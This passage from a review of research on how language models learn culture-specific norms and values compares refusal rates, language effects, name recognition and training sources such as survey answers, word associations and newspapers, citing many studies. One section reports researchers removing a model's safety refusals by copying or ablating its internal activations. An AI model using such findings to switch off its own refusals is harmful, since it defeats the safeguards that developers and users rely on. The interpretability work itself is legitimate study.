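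The pattern is real but small, a gap of 0.028 on a scale from 1 to 4. When the team used a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, chosen with the help of three language models, the gap in average answers disappeared and the gap in the spread of answers halved. They conclude that the veto applies to the narrow set of topics that safety training targets.

The same pattern could also appear if the held-back probabilities were flatter, which would bring them closer to the views of a divided public without any knowledge of those views. This would not easily explain the moderately sensitive questions, where refused answers were no more accurate than given ones. Mislabelled refusals are another possible cause, though a less serious concern. Human reviewers found that 27 per cent of a sample of "refusals" contained an answer, but the gap grew slightly when the team removed the likely mistakes.

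More importantly, the held-back answers may not reflect knowledge of a particular country, such as Morocco. When Zahraei and colleagues compared them with the majority view in the country named in the prompt and in other countries, most models' answers matched the named country only slightly better than the others. A general association between the region and conservative views could explain much of the accuracy.

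### Can researchers lift the block?

The team also tried to stop the model from refusing by changing its internal activity. They found questions that the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model answered for one country but refused for another, and copied its internal activity from the first case into the second. The model then answered in 42 of 48 cases. Copying in the other direction made it refuse in only 7 of 48. This is good evidence that the decision to refuse is partly separate from the answer, although the 48 cases come from only eight questions. These counts don't measure whether the model gave the right country's view.

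A second intervention is less convincing. The team removed the direction in Tulu's internal activity that it associated with refusal, and at the most responsive layer this eliminated every refusal. But removing random directions at that layer eliminated about 88 per cent of refusals, so most of the effect came from disturbing the model in general rather than from removing that particular direction.

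Changes during training also suggest blocking rather than forgetting. Between the instruction-following stage and the final version of OLMo 32B, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9.3 to 35.7 per cent, while the accuracy of the answers it still gave rose from 0.599 to 0.667. Forgetting should have lowered that accuracy. But the pretrained model "refused" 20.5 per cent of the questions before any safety training, so some refusals in this study are probably failures to answer properly. Zahraei and colleagues think that safety training both blocks answers and partly weakens the underlying knowledge.

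Training on more posts would do little for a question that a model answers well when it does not refuse. The team put 11 of the 29 sensitive questions in this group. Changing the prompt's wording is much easier, and asking how an average person in the country would respond, instead of telling the model to imagine being one, cut refusals from 24.1 to 17.6 per cent. Regional training does not prevent refusals by itself either, since ALLaM, a model specialised in Arabic, had the largest gap between its refusals of sensitive and harmless questions.

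Another nine questions, mostly about gender equality, were answered readily but inaccurately. Zahraei and colleagues expect that only training data from the region would improve these answers, but they did not test this. Even for these questions, social media posts may not be the best data to use, since Reddit posts matched national surveys poorly.

This obstacle probably matters less for everyday manners, because developers have little reason to aim safety training at topics like second helpings. It may also matter less in newer models. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than harmless ones and had the highest accuracy of the 26 models, though nearly all the others were open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

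### Knowledge can depend on the language of the question

A Greek model that scores badly on questions about Greek history may not know the history or may struggle with the language. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes across 79 models and 13 languages, pairing each language with a place. They gave the models general questions that need no local knowledge and local questions mostly from exams in each place. They asked both kinds in English and in the local language.

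Local questions may be harder than general ones, so the team couldn't simply subtract percentages. They used the Rasch model from educational testing, which gives each question a difficulty *b* and each model an ability θ:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

Each model gets four abilities, one for each combination of question type and language. Three gaps follow from them:

- GlobalGap = θ(general, local language) − θ(general, English)
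- LocalGap = θ(local, local language) − θ(local, English)
- KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap measures how much worse a model does on general questions in the local language than in English. KnowledgeGap measures whether that drop is smaller for questions about local subjects. For Bengali and Greek, models did worse in the local language on both kinds of question, but the drop was much smaller on local ones, with an average GlobalGap of −0.95 and an average LocalGap of −0.26. If a model answered 60 per cent of both kinds correctly in English, those gaps would mean that it answered about 37 per cent of the general questions and about 54 per cent of the local ones correctly in the local language.

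In the main set of models, KnowledgeGap was positive for 98 per cent of model-language pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often have local knowledge but fail to show it because their command of the language is weak. For Chinese and French, which models handle well, the advantage appeared even without the correction.

The design favours this conclusion, however. The general questions were written in English and translated into the local language by translators, while the local questions were written in the local language and translated into English by a model. Translation usually makes a question a little harder, which would lower the local-language score on general questions and the English score on local ones. Both effects increase KnowledgeGap. Native speakers removed poor translations, but even a careful translation of a Greek legal term can be less familiar than the term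 itself. Models may also have seen some of the exam questions in their original language during pretraining.

Five models, each adapted to a particular language, offer limited evidence about the effect of regional text. All five had a smaller language handicap than the average general model in the same language. KnowledgeGap was larger for the two Greek models and the Polish one, but slightly smaller for the Persian and Arabic ones. Adaptation therefore went with better language skills in all five cases, but with better access to local knowledge in only some. The comparison is with other models, not with the same models before adaptation, and the Polish result rests on 75 questions.

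These are exam questions, so they test knowledge and not norms. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing norms by comparing 13 models' judgements of moral dilemmas with people's. In one dataset, where the human judgements came from speakers of each language, the models still matched people best in English, with an F1 score of 0.75, compared with 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The study didn't correct for how well the models handle each language, so its scores could also hide an advantage for Hindi, but the uncorrected scores reflect the answers people get when they ask in Hindi.

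Regional posts could help a good deal when a model's poor grasp of the language is the obstacle, especially with dialects and informal spelling. But a model that does better on questions about Greek customs after training on Greek posts may only have improved its Greek, in which case Greek posts about video games would have worked as well. Testing it on general questions in Greek would reveal this, because those scores would rise by a similar amount.

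Models may also fail to distinguish between countries that share a language. When Zahraei and colleagues asked questions in Arabic, models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5 per cent of questions, compared with 46.5 per cent in English. More Arabic text in general might not help a model distinguish Morocco from Iraq. Posts in Moroccan dialect might help, because the dialect shows where the writer comes from, but the study did not test dialects.

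### Some names stay hard however often they appear

*Having Beer after Prayer?* attributed the Western bias of Arabic models largely to their training text. A follow-up by two of its researchers, *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025), found that the Arabic language itself also contributes to the bias. Naous and Xu collected 58,086 Arab and Western names of people, places, dishes and other things in both Arabic and English. They put the names into matching passages in the two languages and asked models to pick them out, a task that requires recognising names in text but almost no cultural knowledge. The table gives the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

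| | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Food | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Drinks | 82.7 | 78.2 | 99.1 | 97.7 |

In Arabic, Llama recognised Arab places and women's names much less well than Western ones, but in English it recognised the Arab ones nearly perfectly. This suggests that its training text did include them.

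To see whether frequency mattered, Naous and Xu counted how often each name occurs in mC4, a large public collection of web text, as a stand-in for the models' unpublished training data. The models did best on names with roughly 1,000 to 100,000 occurrences. They did worse on names with fewer than ten, but also on names with more than a million.

The very frequent names are often ordinary words too, and Arabic has no capital letters to mark a name. The name of the dish maqluba, for example, also means "flipped". Most of the largest models scored close to 90 per cent on frequent place names with no other meaning, but barely reached 70 on those that were also ordinary words. Western names rarely have this problem in Arabic, because writers spell them by sound and the result usually has no other meaning. Names can also look the same as words in other languages that use the Arabic script. The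 name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane looks the same as the Persian word for "weight".

How a model's tokeniser splits text may make this worse. It usually gives a very common word a single token and breaks a rarer one into several. Models did worst on place names that were a single token, particularly when the token was also an ordinary word. Naous and Xu suggest that the model then starts from the same representation for the town and the word, and must use context to tell them apart. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies, which have more single-token words, did worse on such names than models with medium-sized ones.

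These causes are hard to separate, because a word with an everyday meaning is both more frequent and more likely to get its own token. The counts also include every use of the word, and most occurrences of "maqluba" may refer to something turned over rather than to the dish. The counts therefore don't show that training on a million mentions of the dish makes a model worse at recognising it.

Regional posts would therefore help most with rare names, such as those of a village or a family dish that hardly appears elsewhere on the web. For a common word with two meanings, extra posts would add examples of both. Long cooking threads could teach the difference better than short posts, because the surrounding words make it clear that the topic is food. Continued pretraining usually keeps the original tokeniser, so training an existing model on regional posts would not fix problems the tokeniser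 causes.

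## Which sources teach local norms and values better than raw posts?

Besides raw posts, researchers have trained models on survey answers, native speakers' word associations, customs extracted from comments, examples based on local news, simulated conversations, and books and newspapers. Word associations and short scenes about etiquette have produced the most encouraging results, but the evidence for each comes from a single study.

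None of the studies cited here trains one copy of a model on such a source and another on raw posts from the same region, then tests both on norms or values. So they can show whether a source improved a model, but not whether raw posts would have improved it more.

### Customs extracted from comments

Since rules like the one about the first dish are rare in posts, a developer could find the relevant comments first and train only on the customs they describe. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CultureBank*, did this with comments from TikTok and Reddit. On TikTok they collected 720,000 English comments from 2019 to 2023, using the hashtags "#culturaldifference" and "#cultureshock", and processed them in five steps:

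1. A small classifier picked out about 400,000 comments that seemed to concern culture.
2. Llama 2 70B converted these into structured records of who does what, in which setting, and whether the commenter agrees that the group behaves this way.
3. A program grouped similar records and dropped any group with fewer than five.
4. Another language model summarised each group as a single statement.
5. The team averaged the agreement scores and removed offensive content and personal details.

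This produced 11,754 statements from TikTok and, with some changes for Reddit's longer comments, 11,236 from Reddit. One statement is that Norwegians eat sweets only on Saturdays, with an agreement level of 0.8. Another is that customers in Australia don't usually tip, with a level of 0.5.

The agreement level improves on a raw comment, which presents one person's impression as fact. But it measures agreement among commenters, not among Norwegians, and a level of 0.8 can mean four comments out of five. In the TikTok test set, 924 of the 1,169 statements came from groups of 20 comments or fewer. Human checkers traced about 93 per cent of a sample of statements to other information online, but a popular stereotype would also pass that check.

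The hashtags also affect whose view a model learns. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people often post about a culture when something has surprised them, so the data overstate striking differences and leave out ordinary life. Outsiders usefully mention rules that locals take for granted, but a woman who has married into the family may misjudge how much the rule about the first dish matters, or assume that the whole country follows it.

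The CultureBank team selected comments by subject and language, not by where the writer lived. The dataset's posts are therefore about regions, but many may not be regional social media data in the sense used here.

### Small gains from CultureBank

Shi and colleagues first trained Llama 2 7B and the larger Mixtral on 9,402 of the TikTok statements. They then trained both models on practical questions about 2,000 statements that the models handled badly. For Mixtral, they tried both ordinary fine-tuning and preference training in this second stage.

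The researchers tested the models on new questions, such as which gesture expresses thanks in Japan, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer conveyed the relevant custom (in this example, that people don't tip). They also tested the models on GlobalOpinionQA and on CultureNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another and has separate answers from American and Indian annotators.

| Model, before → after | CultureBank questions | GlobalOpinionQA | CultureNLI, US | CultureNLI, India |
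|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning | 62.5 → 64.7 | 83.6 → 85.4 | 39.2 → 39.2 | 39.5 → 39.6 |
| Mixtral, fine-tuning | 66.9 → 67.5 | 79.5 → 81.8 | 59.9 → 61.5 | 60.8 → 61.3 |
| Mixtral, preference training | 66.9 → 68.7 | 79.5 → 80.5 | 59.9 → 56.3 | 60.8 → 55.4 |

The largest gain is 2.3 points, and preference training made Mixtral clearly worse on CultureNLI. The GlobalOpinionQA gains may only mean that the models spread their answers more evenly across the options, as was probably true of the Indian models' gains.

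Human judges were more positive. They compared 50 pairs of answers and found the preference-trained Mixtral more culturally aware than the original in 36 per cent and equally good in 49 per cent, leaving 15 per cent in which the original did better. But they found it hard to decide, partly because they didn't belong to those cultures.

Two of the 2026 studies discussed below cite CultureBank, but neither trains a model on it nor tests it. The obvious next experiment is to train one copy of a model on the TikTok statements and another on the raw comments behind them. This would show whether extracting the statements is worth the computing time, which for TikTok was four days on 32 GPUs.

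### Training on survey answers

A survey can include people who never post on social media, and it counts each person once, however often they post. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, used the answers of 2,012 Singaporeans to 214 World Values Survey questions. They divided the respondents into 98 overlapping groups by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, and found each group's most common answer to each question. They trained seven small open models to give a group's most common answer when told to be a typical member of it, such as a typical Chinese Singaporean woman.

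The training groups were defined by one characteristic, or by sex and one other characteristic. The test used different combinations, such as Chinese Buddhists or Malays aged 55 to 64. Training raised average accuracy on these new groups from 45.0 to 62.4 per cent. The best model, Sailor2, rose from 35.6 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 57.4 per cent for GPT-4.1 without this training.

The training set has 10,700 examples, exactly 50 groups times 214 questions, so the models had already seen an answer to every test question, though not from the groups they were tested on. On 49 of the questions, all the groups had the same most common answer, so a model could get those right by memorizing one number per question, without learning anything about Buddhists or Malays.

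The training and test groups also share respondents. A Chinese Buddhist woman's answers help determine the training answers for Chinese people, Buddhists and Chinese women, as well as the test answers for Chinese Buddhists. The result shows that a model can store a survey and recombine its contents, but not that it has learned values that would let it predict Singaporeans' answers to a new question.

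This circularity affects any project that trains and tests on the same survey. A developer could reduce it by removing whole topics, such as religion, from training and testing the model on those. A stricter test would use a different survey, and the strictest would use a task with no questions about values.

Tan and colleagues also asked the models for open-ended answers to the value questions. Another language model judged whether these or GPT-4.1's answers better matched the group's values. The trained models won 32.2 per cent of the comparisons, up from 30.0. This 2.2-point gain was much smaller than the 17.4-point gain on multiple-choice questions, and several of the changes for individual models were not statistically significant.

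### Do all groups benefit?

Before training, the models predicted the answers of Chinese, younger, male and Christian Singaporeans better than those of other groups. Tan and colleagues report that training narrowed the gap between groups in accuracy but widened it in error size. The second finding depends on their choice to measure the gap as a share of the worst group's error.

Before training, the average error for groups defined by age and ethnicity ranged from 0.232 for the best-served group to 0.313 for the worst, a gap of 0.081. After training, it ranged from 0.145 to 0.215, a gap of 0.070. The gap shrank slightly in absolute terms but grew relative to the errors, which fell by a larger percentage. Older Malays were still among the worst served, but training didn't leave them further behind in absolute terms.

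Tan and colleagues also suggest that regional pretraining gives a model a head start, but their results give this little support. They base the suggestion on SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asia, which was the most accurate open model before training, at 53.0 per cent. But the general-purpose Llama 3.1 scored 51.4, and Sailor2, also built for Southeast Asia, was the least accurate.

### From survey answers to behaviour

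In the Re3Culture study, people's questionnaire scores predicted their priorities in concrete situations only slightly better than chance, so there was already reason to doubt that survey training would carry over to behaviour. *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models by training a separate adapter, a small set of added parameters, for each of ten cultures, including Korean, Turkish and Arab culture. The models then classified 68,607 texts in many languages as offensive or not. Because this task differs from the survey, the test avoids the circularity.

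Training on survey data raised the average F1 score of the raw pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B from 23.8 to 27.2. Some of that gain came from following instructions better, since the share of invalid answers fell from 20 to 15 per cent. The chat version, which is closer to what people use, dropped from 30.0 to 28.0, even though its invalid answers fell by about half.

The team then compared the survey with Wikipedia articles about each culture and with NormAd, whose short scenes about etiquette were used this time as training data instead of a test. The table gives average F1 scores for recognising offensive text, from a new set of three runs.

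| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 29.6 | 39.2 | 48.1 |
| Wikipedia | 35.4 | 36.7 | 44.2 |
| NormAd scenes | 38.4 | 37.1 | 48.3 |
| Survey answers and NormAd | 40.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| All three | 38.2 | 37.9 | 44.1 |

For Llama, the NormAd scenes were much more useful than the survey, and the two together worked best. Gemma and Qwen hardly benefited from adding the scenes. The scenes may have helped Llama because each one describes what someone did and whether it was acceptable, which is close to the judgement the test requires. A survey answer about the importance of family doesn't cover specific behaviour, such as what a guest should do at the table.

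### Did the models learn different cultures?

If an adapter has learned about Korea, it should do better on Korean texts than an adapter trained for Turkey. Adilazuarda and colleagues measured this with a score they call C-DIST. For *n* cultures, let *Mⱼᵢ* be the F1 score of the adapter for culture *j* on texts from culture *i*. Then

C-DIST = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*Mᵢᵢ* / maxⱼ *Mⱼᵢ*]

If the Korean adapter scores 30 on Korean texts and the best adapter scores 40, Korea contributes 0.75. The result is 1 when each culture's adapter has the best or tied-best score on that culture's texts.

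Trained on survey data alone, Llama scored 0.76, and its adapters showed almost no tendency in the heatmap to do best on their own culture. The team concludes that survey training tends to blur the differences between cultures. Adding NormAd raised the score to 0.89.

However, if all ten adapters behaved identically, every ratio would be 1 and C-DIST would be perfect, even though the adapters would have learned nothing specific to any culture. Qwen's high scores, between 0.86 and 0.94, may partly reflect similarity among its adapters. For Llama, the team also ranked the adapters on each culture's texts. The rankings matched adapters to cultures more clearly after the team added NormAd, which is better evidence of a real difference.

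Training on the scenes alone lowered scores on MMLU, the test of school and professional subjects. Llama's score fell from 45.4 to 19.6, and Gemma's score after the same training was 8.1. Both models did worse than guessing, so they had probably stopped answering in the required form. Combining the scenes with the survey data avoided the problem.

Many of the test texts are tweets and online comments, so this design would suit a test of raw posts. The team could train another set of adapters on the same amount of unlabelled posts from each country and add the results to the table above.

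### Word associations from native speakers

In word-association tests, Americans often respond to "red" with "danger" or "stop", while Chinese people often respond with "happiness" or "luck". Liu, Manandhar Shrestha and Huang (2026) trained models on associations like these in *ALIGN*. They argue that researchers have used proxies for culture, such as Wikipedia and online communities, because data from people's lived experience are scarce.

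The associations came from Small World of Words, a project psychologists created to study memory. The Chinese part has about 2 million responses that 40,000 speakers in mainland China gave to some 10,000 cue words. For American English, the team kept only responses from native speakers in the United States. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B either to produce the words people associate with a cue or to rank those words by how often people give them.

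The test used 221 World Values Survey questions, in Chinese for China and in English for the United States. The training data contained no survey answers, so the models couldn't succeed by remembering them. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the models' answers and each public's, so lower is better. The team tested each trained model on the country whose associations it had learned from.

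| Model | Distance from Chinese answers | Distance from American answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 0.459 | 0.324 |
| Llama, producing associations | 0.421 | 0.392 |
| Llama, ranking associations | 0.334 | 0.288 |
| Qwen, original | 0.415 | 0.388 |
| Qwen, producing associations | 0.325 | 0.355 |
| Qwen, ranking associations | 0.374 | 0.353 |

Seven of the eight trained models moved closer to the target public's answers. Llama trained to produce American associations moved further from American answers. On the Chinese questions, the best small Qwen model (0.325) did about as well as the original 72-billion-parameter Qwen (0.328).

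A model's answers could again move closer to Chinese opinion just by spreading more evenly across the options, so Liu and colleagues also looked at the 50 questions on which the Chinese and American publics differ most. Qwen was closer to Chinese than to American opinion on 13 of them before training, and on 25 after it learned to produce Chinese associations. Llama's count rose from 20 to 24.

Some of Qwen's answers reversed. Asked to choose between freedom and equality, 34 per cent of Chinese respondents and 77 per cent of Americans chose freedom. Qwen's probability of choosing freedom fell from 83 to 33 per cent, which flattening can't explain. Llama's fell only from 93 to 83 per cent.

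This is the best evidence here that material from local people can change the values a model expresses without training on survey answers. But Qwen's answers are still closer to China's on only half of the 50 questions, so overall it is no closer to China than to the United States. Training on Chinese words may also have helped the models understand the questions by improving their Chinese. Comparing them with a copy trained on Chinese dictionary definitions would show how much of the gain came from the associations themselves.

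Associations also avoid some of the distortions in posts. People give them quickly and without an audience, so they have less reason to hide an unpopular view or exaggerate for attention. However, a list of words can't describe a situation. "Grandmother" might bring to mind "cooking" and "respect", but a model couldn't learn from those words that refusing the first dish is an insult. The study tested values, not norms.

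### Local values with machine-written examples

In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) tried to build a complete set of training data for Sri Lanka. They began by surveying 205 volunteers online, in Sinhala, Tamil and English, about 51 candidate values, and kept the 40 that more than half of respondents endorsed. With a sample this small, a value that 52 per cent endorsed could easily lack majority support in the country, even if the volunteers had been chosen at random.

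The training examples came from Sri Lankan news published between 2009 and 2023. GPT-5-Mini matched 46,717 articles to the 40 values residents had chosen, then turned the articles into about 150,000 short situations, each with an explanation of how it supports a value. Google Translate produced the Sinhala versions. Because every example supports its value, the data contain no cases in which two values conflict, such as when respect for elders clashes with a guest's own preferences at the dinner table.

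The team trained three models on most of these examples, mixed with 50,000 general Sinhala instructions. The test has 1,000 questions in both English and Sinhala. Each asks which of two statements is justifiable, with "both" and "neither" also allowed. The last column below is calculated from the published figures and leaves out invalid answers, on the assumption that the team counted them as wrong.

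| Model, before → after | Accuracy | Invalid answers | Accuracy among valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, all parameters trained | 61.0 → 86.3 | 18.2% → 0% | 74.6 → 86.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, adapter | 61.0 → 79.0 | 18.2% → 0.7% | 74.6 → 79.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, adapter | 64.5 → 73.6 | 13.8% → 1.2% | 74.8 → 74.5 |
| Aya Expanse 8B, adapter | 73.4 → 56.9 | 0.1% → 0.1% | 73.5 → 57.0 |

About half of the smaller Qwen model's 25-point gain, and all of the larger one's, came from giving valid answers more often. Aya got much worse after training, particularly in Sinhala, where its accuracy fell from 65.5 to 40.8 per cent. Yet it was the best of the trained models at writing explanations in English. Muthugala and colleagues suggest that it had learned to explain values, as the training examples do, and that this didn't help it choose between statements.

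The test may also measure little that is specific to Sri Lanka. The training examples and the questions are organised around the same 40 values, including determination, health and generosity, which most societies approve of. Gemma 4 31B scored 95.3 per cent without any of this training. It also made little difference whether the prompt mentioned Sri Lanka or asked about universal values. A test of specifically Sri Lankan values would need situations that Sri Lankans judge differently from people elsewhere.

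LKValues shows that a small group can build such data for a language with few resources. But like the culturally tagged translations that gave Tiny Aya mixed results, it adds little text that local people wrote about their own lives.

### Simulated conversations

If threads teach norms by showing people reacting to one another, a developer could also generate such exchanges. In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, researchers used Llama 3.1 70B to generate conversations between pairs of characters in social situations set in Britain, China, Germany, Mexico and Japan. Filtering left only 509 conversations, with notes on what each speaker intended. The researchers trained smaller models on these and compared the models' answers with those in the World Values Survey.

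The average KL divergence from people's answers fell from 0.601 to 0.511 for Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral 7B barely improved (0.608 to 0.603), and Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse (0.482 to 0.488). As a control, the team trained Llama on conversations about mathematics, which lowered its divergence to 0.582, so about a fifth of Llama's improvement could come from extra training of any kind. Few other studies in this area include such a control.

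The researchers chose not to compare their method with survey-trained models, partly because those models train on the questions this study uses as its test. Their own method has a milder form of the same problem. The instructions for the characters drew on the World Values Survey's cultural map, so some of the survey's findings about each country may have reached the models through the dialogue.

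The team suggests using real human interactions instead of simulated conversations, but says nobody knows how well this would work. Forum threads from each country would be an obvious source. Training one copy of Llama on 509 real threads and another on the simulated conversations would compare the two sources directly.

### Books and newspapers

In the legal argument, local journalism is the most important alternative to posts. In the Arabic test of names and foods, simple models trained on local news showed about as little Western bias as one trained on tweets. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment for Norwegian. Norway's culture ministry had asked the National Library for evidence to help it design a compensation scheme for authors.

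The team first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 40 billion words, excluding books and newspapers whose copyright publishers control. They then trained a separate copy of it on each of nine collections of that excluded material. Every copy received 10,000 further training steps, so the collections can be compared fairly.

| Further training on | Average change over 9 skills | Norwegian language | World knowledge |
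|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | – | 38.3 | 41.1 |
| Newspapers | +6.4% | 58.2 | 41.6 |
| Nonfiction books | +3.2% | 52.5 | 41.1 |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.5% | 54.5 | 41.9 |
| Fiction books | −1.4% | 41.2 | 39.7 |

Newspapers were more useful than books, and fiction lowered the average score. But almost all of the gain from newspapers was in language and translation. The model's scores for Norwegian language (grammar, commas and idioms) and translation rose by 31.2 points in total, while its scores on the other seven skills fell by 4.8 points in total. World knowledge is the only skill that includes facts about culture, though its tests also cover science, history and geography, and its score rose by less than half a point.

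The comparison with the original model is less fair than the comparisons between collections. No copy continued training on the original mixture for 10,000 steps, so part of any gain over the original model may come from extra training alone.

The extra material mattered less when training started from Mistral 7B, an existing model. Adding it raised the total score over all nine skills from 480.3 to 483.0, but lowered world knowledge from 53.3 to 51.5. Mistral had scored 58.9 on world knowledge before any of this Norwegian training. Most national projects would also adapt an existing model, and for them more local text may not add local knowledge.

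This experiment can't settle whether newspapers teach Norwegian culture better than posts, because it had no collection of social media text and none of its tests measured Norwegian norms or values. The lack of such tests may make fiction the most underrated source. A novel can show a family falling silent when a guest pushes away his plate, but a test of comma use won't detect whether a model learned anything from that scene.

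Adding a collection of Norwegian forum threads would have taken a small share of the project's compute. Each of the nine further training runs took between 4,800 and 9,100 GPU-hours, out of about 270,000 for the whole project.

The team also had trouble with permissions. After hearing the results, some rights-holders demanded a new interpretation of the agreements covering their newspapers, even for material in the supposedly unrestricted collection. The team could not release its original models, so it removed about a billion words and trained replacement models, which performed about as well.

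### How the sources compare

For norms, scenes that state a rule and apply it look more promising than survey answers, although only Llama clearly benefited. For values, the evidence is strongest for word associations, because the models improved on a survey that was not in their training data. Newspapers mainly improved language skills. Surveys and association tasks are also less intrusive than collecting posts, because they use volunteers who know they are taking part in research.

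The last row of the table shows the best-controlled result for raw posts, which comes from the Nigerian study of hate speech. The tests and models differ between rows, so the scores can't be used to rank the sources.

| Source | What the study tested | Main result | What it needs | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs extracted from comments (Shi and colleagues) | Customs and opinions | Gains of up to 2.3 points, some losses | About 3,100 GPU-hours to process TikTok comments | English comments, often from surprised outsiders |
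| Survey answers (Tan and colleagues) | Values and opinions | 45.0 → 62.4% on multiple choice, but only 2.2 points more wins in free writing | A large survey with details of each respondent | Same questions in training and test |
| Survey answers plus etiquette scenes (Adilazuarda and colleagues) | Recognising offensive text | Llama 40.9, against 29.6 with the survey alone | Scenes with reliable local rules | Little change for Gemma and Qwen |
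| Word associations (Liu and colleagues) | Values and opinions | Qwen's distance from Chinese answers 0.415 → 0.325 | Responses from tens of thousands of native speakers | No test of norms, and one model got worse |
| Local values with machine-written examples (Muthugala and colleagues) | Judgements about values | Qwen 4B 61.0 → 86.3%, Aya 73.4 → 56.9% | A small survey, a news archive and a strong model | Much of the gain is valid formatting |
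| Simulated conversations (*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*) | Values | Llama's divergence 0.601 → 0.511, no gain for Qwen 7B | A strong model to play the characters | No real people, and hints from the survey |
| Newspapers (de la Rosa and colleagues) | Language skills and general knowledge | Average up 6.4%, world knowledge 41.1 → 41.6 | Publishers' permission and 4,800 GPU-hours | No test of norms or values |
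| Raw posts (Tonneau and colleagues) | Recognising local hate speech | 33.1, against 22.5 with multilingual tweets | 198 million tweets containing personal data | More English in the Nigerian tweets, and researchers' own definition of hate |
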